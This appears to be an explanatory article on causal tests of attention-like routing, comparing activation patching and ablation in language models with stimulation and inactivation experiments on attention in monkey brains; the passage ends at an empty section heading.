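# Causal tests of attention-like routing in neural networks

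## What a controller is, and how it can be active without controlling anything

Attention-like routing means that the information a neural network's later stages use varies with the input. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Training sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are its activations. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

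Most activations carry content, such as which word is at a position. Others seem to set how much of that content reaches later layers. A *controller* is a part of a network whose output supposedly sets which information later stages use, and *downstream processing* is the later computation that the controller supposedly influences. A *selection effect* is a change that the controller causes in how strongly the output depends on one input rather than another.

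The definition includes the word "supposedly" because people usually identify a controller by observing its activity, which rises when the network uses one source of information and falls when it uses another. This correlation doesn't show that the activity selects the source. A lamp on a railway control panel also changes whenever the points switch, but breaking the lamp doesn't redirect the trains. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain cells whose firing follows attention. An *interference test* addresses this problem by disturbing a controller's output, or its path to later stages, and measuring the effects on those stages and on behaviour.

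### Gates, attention heads and routers

The simplest controller is a gate, a number that multiplies a signal. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, built one into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. With the gate, the update becomes

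new h = h + g · F(h)

where h is the running vector, F(h) is what the layer would normally add, and g is a number that a small controller computes from the input. At g = 1 the layer adds its full contribution. At g = 0 it adds nothing.

An *attention head* brings in information from other token positions. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For the current token the head computes a vector q, the query. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key k and a value v. The match between the query and a key is their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add), divided by the square root of the vectors' length d. A function named softmax then turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values by those weights:

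aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

When a language model generates text, a mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so the head draws only on the current token and earlier ones. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer. Here, the weights a are the controller's output, and the values v are the *payload*, the information the head copies. Suppose two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0, and values of 4 and 1. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 3.64. If both values were 4, the output would be 4 regardless of the weights.

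The third example works on whole sub-networks. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many of them, the experts, and a *router* that picks a few for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave the design its sparse form: the layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by a gate value, and the router sets all but the top k gate values to zero, so the network need not compute the other experts at all. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, write out a common current version:

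z = W x  (one score per expert)

p = softmax(z)

S = the k experts with the largest p

output = Σ over j in S of (pⱼ / m) · Eⱼ(x), where m is the sum of p over S

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the router keeps the first two experts and rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) allows a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately, in place of the softmax, and makes the rescaling optional. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores.

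*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes the router as a part that outputs a control signal and leaves the input unchanged. This is a fair description of the architecture, and it also applies to the gate and the attention weights. Each controller's output is a multiplier in the formula, so it must have some influence on the next step. But we can infer very little from the architecture about the controller's effect on the final output. The two chosen experts may compute nearly the same thing, the tokens may hold the same payload, or later layers may not use what the head adds.

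Even a router's list of chosen experts can mislead, because a chosen expert may contribute nothing. Brogueira and colleagues trained routers with alternatives to softmax that can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. One of these, sparsemax, puts all the weight on the top expert whenever its score is at least 1 higher than the runner-up's, as it is for the four scores above. The second expert is still chosen, but its weight is zero. In their billion-parameter model with another such function, normmax, this happened in 21% of routing decisions, though a log of the router's choices would have listed two experts every time.

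### Three networks that give the same answer

A small example shows the difference between activity and control. A network receives two signals, s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1, and a cue c that indicates which one to report (c = 1 for s₁, c = 0 for s₂). The network contains a number g that always equals the cue. Here are three ways to build it.

Network A: output = g·s₁ + (1 − g)·s₂

Network B: output = c·s₁ + (1 − c)·s₂

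Network C: output = (s₁ + s₂)/2 + 1.5·g

With the cue on s₁, g is 1 and all three networks output 4, so recording g can't distinguish them. If we force g to 0 without changing the cue, network A's output drops to 1, which is the other signal. Network B's output stays at 4, because the network reads the cue directly and its g is a copy that doesn't affect the output. Network C's output drops to 2.5.

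So g is a cause of the output in both A and C, but it is a working controller only in A. Raising s₁ from 4 to 6 increases network A's output by 2 when g is 1 and by 0 when g is 0, so g determines whether s₁ affects the output. In network C, the same change increases the output by 1 whichever value g has. Its g adds a fixed amount to the output and doesn't affect which signal the output comes from.

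| Hypothesis about g | Recording | Disruption: force g from 1 to 0 | Changed input: raise s₁ by 2, at g = 1 and at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting controller (A) | g follows the cue | Output moves to the other signal (4 to 1) | Effect depends on g (+2 and 0) |
| Unused correlate (B) | g follows the cue | No change (4 and 4) | Same effect (+2 and +2) |
| Non-selective influence (C) | g follows the cue | Output changes (4 to 2.5) | Same effect (+1 and +1) |

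The recording column is the same in every row, and the disruption column distinguishes only B. To tell A from C, we need four runs, with s₁ low and high at each value of g. We calculate the difference s₁ makes at each value, then subtract one difference from the other. The result is 2 − 0 = 2 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for C.

Someone might object that C is a poor rival, since it cannot do the task. That is true as it stands. The *cue effect*, the difference in output when only the instruction about what to select changes, is 3 in A and B and only 1.5 in C, which answers 2.5 where it should answer 1. But a small repair removes the giveaway:

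output = c·s₁ + (1 − c)·s₂ + 1.5·(g − c)

In ordinary use g equals c, so the last term vanishes and the network is always right. If g is forced to 0 while the cue is on s₁, the output falls to 2.5, exactly as in C, even though the cue alone still does all the selecting. Good task performance, together with damage when a component is disrupted, therefore does not show that the component is a selecting controller.

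The test must also raise s₂, because raising s₁ alone does not distinguish A from a plain volume control, output = g·(s₁ + s₂). In both, raising s₁ has an effect at g = 1 and none at g = 0. Raising s₂ has that same pattern in the volume control, but in A raising s₂ by 2 adds 0 at g = 1 and 2 at g = 0. This is why the definition of a selection effect refers to one input *rather than* another. The difference can be measured as the output's sensitivity to s₁ minus its sensitivity to s₂. In A it equals 2g − 1, which goes from +1 to −1 as g goes from 1 to 0. In C and in the volume control it is 0 for every g.

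### Why decoding a variable does not show that the network uses it

Much of the evidence about real networks comes from methods that could not tell network B from network A. The usual method is probing, in which a researcher records activations and trains a separate small model to predict some variable from them. A probe on g in network B would predict the cue perfectly.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this falls short by comparing it to a problem known in neuroscience as "decoding from the retina". The brain identifies an object in view using signals from the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could name the object from the retina's activity, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. Similarly, in a network whose layers form a chain, a sufficiently powerful probe can read from an earlier layer anything that a probe can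 read from a later one, because the later layer gets its information from the earlier one.

A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. Ivanova and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, whose probe memorised random labels, and Ravichander and colleagues, who inserted a property at random into half of the inputs in a synthetic dataset and found that probes could still decode it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report that neuroscientists have similarly concluded that the activity profiles of the single neurons they record are often not enough to explain how a system computes.

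Probes are still useful for finding candidates. Ivanova and colleagues recommend using them to choose where to intervene, then basing the causal claim on the intervention. They add that an intervention, like a probe, may not show where processing happens. If deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer hurts performance, the network may still process parts of speech several layers later.

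For the same reason, variation in a controller's values is weak evidence. Li and colleagues distinguish a controller whose values change with the input from a model that *depends* on which values go with which input. Their gate produced different values for different tokens, but one constant per layer worked nearly as well. The model hardly used the variation between tokens, which is the part that looks most like attention, but the differences between layers did matter, so it was not quite a network B.

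### Ablation and activation patching

In the toy networks, anyone can read the formula and set g by hand. A trained model has millions or billions of weights and no readable formula, so the experimenter has to choose which activations to change and what to replace them with. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of an intervention as fixing chosen variables at chosen values while the rest of the network computes as usual.

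*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the common replacements. Zero ablation writes in zeros. Mean ablation writes in the component's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation writes in the value from a run on a different input. The choice matters even in network A. Zero ablation doesn't remove control there, because g = 0 makes the network report s₂, and the output falls to 1. If the cue names each signal half the time, mean ablation sets g to 0.5, so the network weights both signals equally and outputs 2.5, which is what it does without a preference.

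*Activation patching* replaces an internal value in one run with the value recorded in another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the stored clean value, and see how far the answer moves from "Rome" back to "Paris".

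The two prompts have the same grammar and topic, so the patch transfers only what differs between them. Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the landmark.

Patching also runs in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is the same operation as resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching from clean into corrupted tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching from corrupted into clean tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. If the answer needs both of two parts, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, and corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either part is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so that part looks idle when it is not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank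 Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching a component can flip a decision that no single ablation would flip. A disagreement between patching and ablation therefore doesn't show that either method went wrong.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows that the choice of activations to patch also matters. Their small network decides whether two inputs are both 1, using two internal units, h₁ and h₂. It answers yes when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. On inputs 0 and 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94, so the total is −1.2 and the answer is no. Patching in h₁ from a run where both inputs are 1 changes its value to 0.60 and the total to −0.26. The answer is still no, although it would be yes if h₁ alone carried the first input. The network spreads each input across both units, and when Geiger and colleagues patched along a rotated direction that mixed the two, it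 gave the expected answers. A null result from patching one unit may therefore only mean that the controller includes more than that unit.

### Measuring the change in the output

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most results in later sections use one of three measures based on these values.

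The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the name-completion task of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the average difference is about 3.5, so the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to full recovery.

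The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, usually averaged over a long text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.69 nats means the probability of the correct token has halved.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the output probabilities of all tokens before and after a disturbance. If P is the clean distribution and Q is the disturbed one, the divergence is Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t. It is zero only if P and Q are identical.

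An invented example with a three-token vocabulary shows how much the measures can differ. The correct answer is "Paris" and the rival is "Rome".

| Run | Paris | Rome | Other | Logit difference | NLL | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Disturbance that favours Rome | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Disturbance that hurts both | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.45 |

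The second disturbance is much worse than the first by NLL and KL divergence, but it doesn't change the logit difference between Paris and Rome. If each city is the answer that follows from a different part of the input, the logit difference comes closest to measuring selection, while NLL and KL divergence measure damage of any kind.

Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference because it can detect attention heads that probability misses. When they patched heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, scoring by probability detected only one of two known heads that push against the right answer, while scoring by logit difference detected both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens all its probabilities will lower the wrong answer's score,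 which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. They advise checking each answer's score separately.

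## How neuroscientists test whether a brain area directs attention

A neuron in the visual system responds to one part of the scene, its *receptive field*, and responds more strongly to some objects there than to others. In V4, an area of the visual cortex, a receptive field is wide enough to hold several objects. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes a monkey's V4 neuron that fires more for a red vertical bar than for a green horizontal one, with both bars in its receptive field. When the monkey attends to neither bar, the neuron fires at roughly the average of the rates that each would produce alone. When the monkey searches for one of the bars, the neuron fires as if the other were absent, so its rate rises for the red bar and drops for the green one.

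Suppose the neuron fires 40 spikes (electrical pulses) per second for the red bar alone and 10 for the green bar alone. When both bars are present, it fires at about 25 without attention, about 40 with attention on the red bar, and about 10 with attention on the green bar. These are the outputs of network A, g·s₁ + (1 − g)·s₂, at g = 0.5, 1 and 0. Something in the brain must set g, but we can't tell what from the V4 neuron's firing.

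Attention also raises the response to a single object in the receptive field, in V4 by about 20%. Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, call the stronger response to attended stimuli the best-understood correlate of selective vision. The brain may use this stronger response to select what to act on, or the response may be a by-product of a selection made elsewhere, like the idle g in network B. Brains do contain such idle signals. For example, some neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to certain mismatched images in the two eyes, although the images produce no coherent impression of depth (Cicmil and Krug, 2015, *Playing the electric light orchestra*).

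### Stimulating the frontal eye field

The frontal eye field, a region near the front of the brain, helps control eye movements. It contains a map of visual space, and a strong enough current at one site makes the eyes jump to the corresponding place. A weaker current leaves the eyes still. In *Control of eye movements and spatial attention*, Moore and Fallah (2001) applied weak currents while monkeys performed an attention task. The monkeys did better, but only when the object they had to attend to was at the place the stimulated site represented.

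Two years later, a follow-up experiment on two monkeys added recordings from V4. The experimenters located a V4 neuron's receptive field, then applied a strong current to a site in the frontal eye field to see whether the eyes moved into that receptive field or somewhere else. Then, while the monkey looked at a central point, they applied a weaker current, on average 55% of what was needed to move the eyes. The current lasted 50 milliseconds, and they compared the neuron's firing in the 70 milliseconds after it stopped with its firing on trials without current.

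The current raised one neuron's firing rate by 22 spikes per second when the receptive field contained the neuron's preferred bar, by 12 when it contained a poorly matched bar, and by 2 when it was empty. Only the 22-spike increase was statistically reliable for that neuron, but the same pattern held across the population. A gate would produce this pattern, because a multiplier has more effect on a larger signal. A fixed addition, as in network C, would have raised the rate equally in all three cases.

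The average increase was largest when the site matched the receptive field, the preferred stimulus was in the receptive field, and a distractor was visible elsewhere. It was 10.4 spikes per second on a response of 48, or 22%, close to the ordinary effect of attention in V4. When the site matched the distractor's location instead, the response to the same preferred stimulus fell by 5.1 spikes per second. This reversal is strong evidence for selection, because a general boost to vision would have raised the response in both cases.

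It also helps rule out some other explanations. Weak currents might cause tiny eye movements that refresh the image, but these movements would not depend on whether the stimulated site matched the receptive field. Current could also have travelled backwards along the fibres that some V4 neurons send to the frontal eye field, but then those neurons should have fired more even with nothing in their receptive fields.

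The monkeys in the V4 experiment were not doing an attention task, so the evidence about performance and the evidence about V4 came from separate experiments. Stimulation, like patching a clean activation into a corrupted run, tests only sufficiency, not whether attention normally depends on the frontal eye field. *Lesions of prefrontal cortex reduce attentional modulation of neuronal responses and synchrony* describes the evidence for that dependence as equivocal. In that study, surgically removing lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the frontal eye field, weakened the effect of attention on V4.

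Better performance after stimulating a brain area doesn't show that the area is the source of attention. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* reports that applying current to V4, the supposed recipient of the attention signal, improved detection by 30% when the current came at least 200 milliseconds before the target. Stimulating the supposed recipient can therefore produce much the same benefit as stimulating the supposed sender.

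Newer methods give experimenters more control over what they disturb. *Transcranial focused ultrasound remotely modulates extrastriate visual cortex* replaces the electrode in the frontal eye field with a steered ultrasound beam from outside the skull, so researchers can record the effects in V4 without inserting anything at the stimulated site. Yu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used light to activate only the frontal eye field neurons that project to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, rather than the whole area. However, they measured effects on eye movements, and the path that moves the eyes may not be the one that directs attention while the eyes are still.

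### Attention fails while the visual cortex looks normal

The superior colliculus also contains a map of visual space and controls eye movements. Experimenters temporarily silence part of it by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA. In *Inactivation of primate superior colliculus* (2009), monkeys had learned to attend to a cued stimulus and ignore distractors without looking at either. When experimenters silenced part of the colliculus, the monkeys ignored the cued signals in the affected region of the visual field.

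Zénon and Krauzlis tested whether the colliculus produces the enhancement in visual cortex, in which case silencing the colliculus would remove it. They recorded from MT and MST, two cortical areas that process motion, while monkeys watched for a change in the direction of moving dots. Silencing the colliculus impaired the monkeys' performance, but the neurons showed the same enhancement for the cued location as before.

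The experiment shows that the enhancement in MT and MST isn't *sufficient* for attention to work, but it doesn't show that the enhancement is useless. The cortical enhancement and the colliculus could act like two gates in series. Closing the second gate, the colliculus, blocks the output and leaves activity at the first intact, even if the output needs both. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* (Herman, Arcizet and Krauzlis, 2020) interprets the result in roughly this way. Because the task relies on signals from MT and MST, the paper suggests that the colliculus affects how another part of the brain uses those signals.

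A division of labour could still have rescued the cortical account. Perhaps the visual cortex improves perception of the attended stimulus, while the colliculus only decides which of several stimuli should guide the response. To check, one has to separate a monkey's ability to detect a change from its willingness to report one. The standard measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A monkey with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2. If it merely becomes more cautious, it might drop to 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms, which is still a d′ of 2. If hits fall to 50% and false alarms stay at 16%, d′ falls to 1, and the monkey really is worse at telling change from no change.

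A cue to the right location normally improves this sensitivity. Lovejoy and Krauzlis found that the improvement disappeared when they silenced the colliculus. If the division-of-labour account were right, the improvement should have survived, because the cortex was still intact.

### Looking for the effect in other areas

MT and MST are only two of the more than 30 visual areas that Cicmil and Krug count in primates, so the missing effect could have been in another area. Experimenters therefore scanned monkeys' whole brains with fMRI, which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They silenced the colliculus in some sessions and the frontal eye field in others. Attention-related activity fell markedly, most of all in a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a fold along the side of the brain. Silencing that region itself caused similar attention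 deficits. Both results make it a better candidate than MT or MST for a step between the colliculus and behaviour.

Herman and colleagues studied the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure below the cortex that receives signals from the visual cortex and, indirectly, from the colliculus. Two monkeys held a joystick and released it if the dots at a cued location changed direction, but not if the dots at the other location did. The researchers recorded 281 caudate neurons before and during silencing of one colliculus, and followed 194 of them throughout.

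Each side of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, and the colliculus connects almost entirely to the caudate on its own side. Herman and colleagues silenced the colliculus on the side where they were recording in nine sessions and, as a control, the opposite colliculus in four. The table gives the share of neurons that preferred a cue in one half of the visual field, and the accuracy of a decoder trained to identify the cue's side and the stage of the trial from the neurons' activity. The decoder had ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

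| | Recorded side, before | Recorded side, silenced | Other side, before | Other side, silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons preferring a cue in the opposite half of the visual field | 45% | 16% | 28% | 36% |
| Neurons preferring a cue in the same half | 16% | 34% | 19% | 19% |
| Decoder accuracy | 70% | 47% | 71% | 72% |

The control matters because the monkeys performed worse in both kinds of session. Across all 13 sessions, they detected fewer changes when the cue was in the affected half of the visual field. If frustration or drowsiness had disrupted the caudate signals, silencing either colliculus should have disrupted them. With only four control sessions and 53 neurons, a small effect could have gone undetected, but one as large as the 23-point fall in decoder accuracy would probably have been detected.

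When the cue was in the affected half, the monkeys missed more changes there and responded more often to changes at the location they should have ignored. Their responses shifted from one input to the other, whereas a general drop in responsiveness would have reduced responses to both.

Average firing in the caudate hardly changed (from 5.2 to 5.8 spikes per second on the recorded side, not a significant difference). But of 63 neurons that had preferred a cue in the opposite half of the visual field, 14 kept that preference, 14 reversed it and 35 lost it. Measuring only average activity would have missed this change. The result covers only the link from colliculus to caudate. Showing that the altered caudate signals caused the errors would require disturbing the caudate as well.

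Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, recorded from neurons in the frontal eye field of two monkeys. In some blocks, the monkeys had to report changes in moving dots. In others, they had to ignore the dots and report a change in brightness at the centre. The neurons responded more strongly to the dots when the monkeys had to report changes in them. Silencing the superior colliculus reduced both this difference and the monkeys' hit rate.

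In *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS during inactivation*, Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) used a similar task to measure local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations produced by many cells together. During silencing, the effect of attention on these fluctuations fell by about 50% in the frontal eye field. It hardly changed on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, although the effect on spikes there was robust. So whether the colliculus appears to influence a region can depend on which signal the experimenter records. Both reports are conference abstracts, and Katz and Krauzlis do not state the size of the reduction they found.

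These findings complicate the stimulation experiments, which seemed to identify the frontal eye field as a source of attention signals. The frontal eye field's attention signals depend partly on the colliculus, and Yu and colleagues studied a direct projection from the frontal eye field back to the colliculus. In a loop like this, there may be no single area that controls attention.

### Comparing the strength of two disturbances

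If silencing one brain area impairs attention more than silencing another, the first area may be more important, or the drug used for silencing may have worked better there. *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention* (Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis, 2018) addresses this problem by measuring eye movements. The frontal eye field and superior colliculus both help to produce eye movements, so silencing either one slows movements towards the affected part of the visual field. The amount of slowing indicates how strongly the drug acted.

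They silenced the colliculus in 46 sessions and the frontal eye field in 23, in the same two monkeys, and ran 30 sham sessions. In each session the monkeys performed an eye-movement task and an attention task. For the attention task, they had to look at the centre and release a joystick if either of two patches of moving dots changed direction. Bollimunta and colleagues calculated two numbers per session:

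slowing = delay of eye movements into the affected region − delay outside it

attention deficit = (detection outside − detection inside) during silencing − (detection outside − detection inside) before

The second formula is a difference of differences, like the test that distinguished networks A and C. If the drug made the monkey equally worse at detecting changes in both patches, the result would be zero.

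Each extra 10 milliseconds of slowing was associated with an extra 3.1 percentage points of attention deficit when the colliculus was silenced, but 0.8 points when the frontal eye field was silenced. Reliable attention deficits appeared at 50–75 milliseconds of slowing for the colliculus and at 100–150 milliseconds for the frontal eye field. To check that the larger number of collicular sessions wasn't responsible for the difference, Bollimunta and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 23 collicular sessions. The collicular slope was steeper than the frontal eye field slope in 999 of them.

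An uncalibrated test could easily mislead. In one frontal eye field session, eye movements slowed by 50 milliseconds and the attention measure moved 7 points in the wrong direction. In another, they slowed by 116 milliseconds and the attention deficit was 23 points. A researcher who had only the first session might have concluded that the frontal eye field plays no role in attention.

This comparison assumes that equal slowing of eye movements means equal silencing. Bollimunta and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead match the areas by attention deficit and conclude that the frontal eye field matters more for eye movements. They consider this unlikely because permanent damage to the colliculus impairs eye movements for good, while damage to the frontal eye field impairs them only temporarily. Another concern is that attention and eye movements may depend on different neurons in different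 layers of the frontal eye field. However, muscimol spreads about 2 millimetres or more from the injection, enough to cover the full thickness of the cortex.

Silencing also improved performance outside the affected region. In sessions that measured the smallest change in direction the monkeys could detect, this threshold rose inside the affected region and fell outside it. This happened in all three such sessions for the colliculus and in four of five for the frontal eye field. A shift in competition between the two patches can explain the improvement, but a general impairment can't.

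### Silencing an area for a moment

Muscimol acts for the rest of a session. Optogenetics works much faster. Experimenters give neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch them off for a chosen moment. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic Manipulation of Covert Attention in the Nonhuman Primate*, briefly suppressed the colliculus just as the stimulus changed. Detection got worse when the cued stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field, but not when it was elsewhere or when it was the only stimulus on the screen. The monkey could therefore still see the stimulus and move the joystick, and had trouble only when it had to select one stimulus over another. Mice may depend on the colliculus at a similar time. *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* describes an earlier experiment in which suppressing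 one side of the colliculus immediately after a visual change caused major detection failures.

*Dissociable neuronal substrates of visual feature attention and working memory* (Mendoza-Halliday, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used timing to separate these two functions, which researchers often attribute to the same neurons. Two monkeys saw dots moving in one direction for 0.8 seconds and had to remember that direction through a blank 3.2-second delay. Two overlapping sheets of dots then appeared, moving in opposite directions. The monkeys had to report a brief speed change in the sheet moving in the remembered direction and ignore any change in the other. The dots filled the screen and the change could occur anywhere, so attending to one place didn't help.

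Red light on both sides of the head switched off neurons in posterior lateral prefrontal cortex for up to 2 seconds, either during the delay or while the monkeys attended to the dots. The light came on in a random half of the trials. It significantly changed the firing of about a third of the recorded neurons, nearly always reducing it, and the experimenters estimated that it affected about 5 million neurons.

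During the attention period, the light reduced accuracy in all 22 sessions with one monkey and in 93% of 44 sessions with the other. During the delay, it had no significant effect on accuracy or reaction time. In the monkey that made enough errors to analyse, responses to the target fell while responses to the distractor rose slightly, though not significantly, which again suggests a problem with selection.

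Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues also recorded in the prefrontal region itself and in MT, MST and LIP, a parietal area. Light during the attention period lowered firing in all four. The difference in firing between attending to one direction and attending to the other shrank in the prefrontal region and in MST. In LIP it shrank only among neurons that carried no memory signal, and in MT it didn't shrink significantly. *Cholinergic manipulations affect sensory responses but not attentional enhancement in macaque MT* reports a similar result with drugs, which changed how strongly MT neurons responded without significantly changing how much attention affected those responses. A change in a later area's activity therefore doesn't by itself show that selection has changed.

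Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues conclude that this prefrontal region is critical for attention to visual features but not for working memory. The evidence for the attention claim is stronger. During the delay, the light lowered prefrontal firing, but the remaining activity still distinguished the remembered directions as well as before. Because the memory signal survived, the monkeys' good performance doesn't show that they could do without it. The delay condition is still a good control for the attention result, because the same light on the same tissue didn't impair performance when applied a few seconds earlier.

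Experiments on people have to be gentler. In *Concurrent neuroimaging and neurostimulation reveals a causal role for dlPFC*, Jackson, Feredoes and colleagues (2021) applied magnetic pulses through the scalp to the right prefrontal cortex of 20 volunteers during fMRI. The volunteers judged either the colour or the shape of an object and ignored the other feature. On each trial, three pulses began 75 milliseconds after the object appeared, at either a high intensity or a low one that served as the control. A decoder using activity in other frontal and parietal regions identified the relevant feature correctly 56.8% of the time with weak pulses and 51.4% with strong ones, where chance was 50%. For the irrelevant feature, the figures were 54.2% and 55.0%. The strong pulses thus weakened the coding of the relevant feature and had no detectable effect on the coding of the irrelevant one. The effect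 was small, and its consequences for behaviour remain unclear because the pulses didn't significantly change accuracy in the task.

### Four rules for an interference test

These experiments were hard to do, and their mistakes and disagreements support four rules for testing a controller in an artificial network.

1. Measure both downstream processing and behaviour. From behaviour alone, Zénon and Krauzlis would have had no reason to doubt that silencing the colliculus removed the enhancement in MT and MST. From those recordings alone, they might have thought that silencing it did nothing. In a small network trained on a similar cueing task, an experimenter can record every unit, but still has to measure the selection effect and not just any change in activity.

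2. Test whether the effect is specific to a place or a time. This requires a *matched control*, a disturbance of the same kind and size applied where the hypothesis predicts no effect. Herman and colleagues used the other colliculus, and Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues used another part of the trial. For an attention head, it could be an equally large change to a different head, or to the same head at a token where the cue doesn't matter.

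3. Calibrate the strength of the disturbance. Before comparing two components, the experimenter needs a separate measure of how far each disturbance went, as Bollimunta and colleagues had in eye movements. Before accepting a null result, the experimenter should check that the disturbance really altered the signal in question. Even then the rest of the system may have compensated, as *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports for some brain areas after parietal silencing.

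4. Don't assume that the best-known correlate is the cause. Researchers had studied the enhancement in visual cortex for decades before Zénon and Krauzlis found it intact in monkeys whose attention was failing. Attention weights are the corresponding signal in a transformer, since they are easy to record and already have the right name, and they need the same test.

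## Removing or disturbing the controller in small trained networks

An experimenter can disturb part of a small artificial network after training, or train a second copy without that part. The second approach has no good counterpart in the animal experiments. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) used both approaches in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* to test the theory that the brain controls its attention with the help of an *attention schema*, a simplified internal model of its own attention.

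### An agent that moves its own attention window

Their agent plays catch on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. A ball appears in the top row and reaches the bottom in ten steps, moving diagonally at first and then straight down, so the agent can't tell from its starting point where it will land. The agent slides a three-pixel paddle along the bottom row. The ball is a single black pixel, and at every step each pixel around it also has a 50% chance of turning black. The picture is clean only inside a 3-by-3-pixel window, which starts over the ball and which the agent must then move one step at a time.

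The schema is a second 10 by 10 grid, empty except for a black square that marks where the window is. It doesn't show the ball. Wilterson and Graziano supplied it as an extra input, so the agent didn't have to learn it. The agent is a network with three layers of 200 units, which learned by trial and error over 150,000 games. It gained half a point for every step with the ball inside the window and lost half a point for every other step. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball or lost 2 for missing it. A perfect game was worth 5 points for tracking and 2 for catching.

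Here the window selects which part of the picture the agent can use. The controller network moves the window and takes the schema as one of its inputs. Wilterson and Graziano could therefore switch off either attention itself or only the information that helps steer it.

Fully equipped agents scored about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching. To switch off attention, the experimenters filled the window with the same noise as the rest of the picture. The tracking score fell sharply but stayed above zero. In a control test, they left out the window and removed five noise pixels at random, about as many as the window normally removes. The tracking score then peaked at about 0.5, so a slightly cleaner picture overall did not replace a clean patch in the right place.

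The experimenters switched off the schema by blanking the second grid. The window still cleaned the pixels beneath it and the agent could still move it, but trained agents tracked the ball much worse. Agents trained with a blank grid from the start reached only about 0.4. These agents did even worse when the experimenters filled the window with noise, so the window had been helping them. Removing the schema had therefore damaged the control of attention but not attention itself.

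The agents without a schema failed even though they could, in principle, have worked out where the window was from the clean patch in the noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to do this.

### Removing a part before training or disturbing it afterwards

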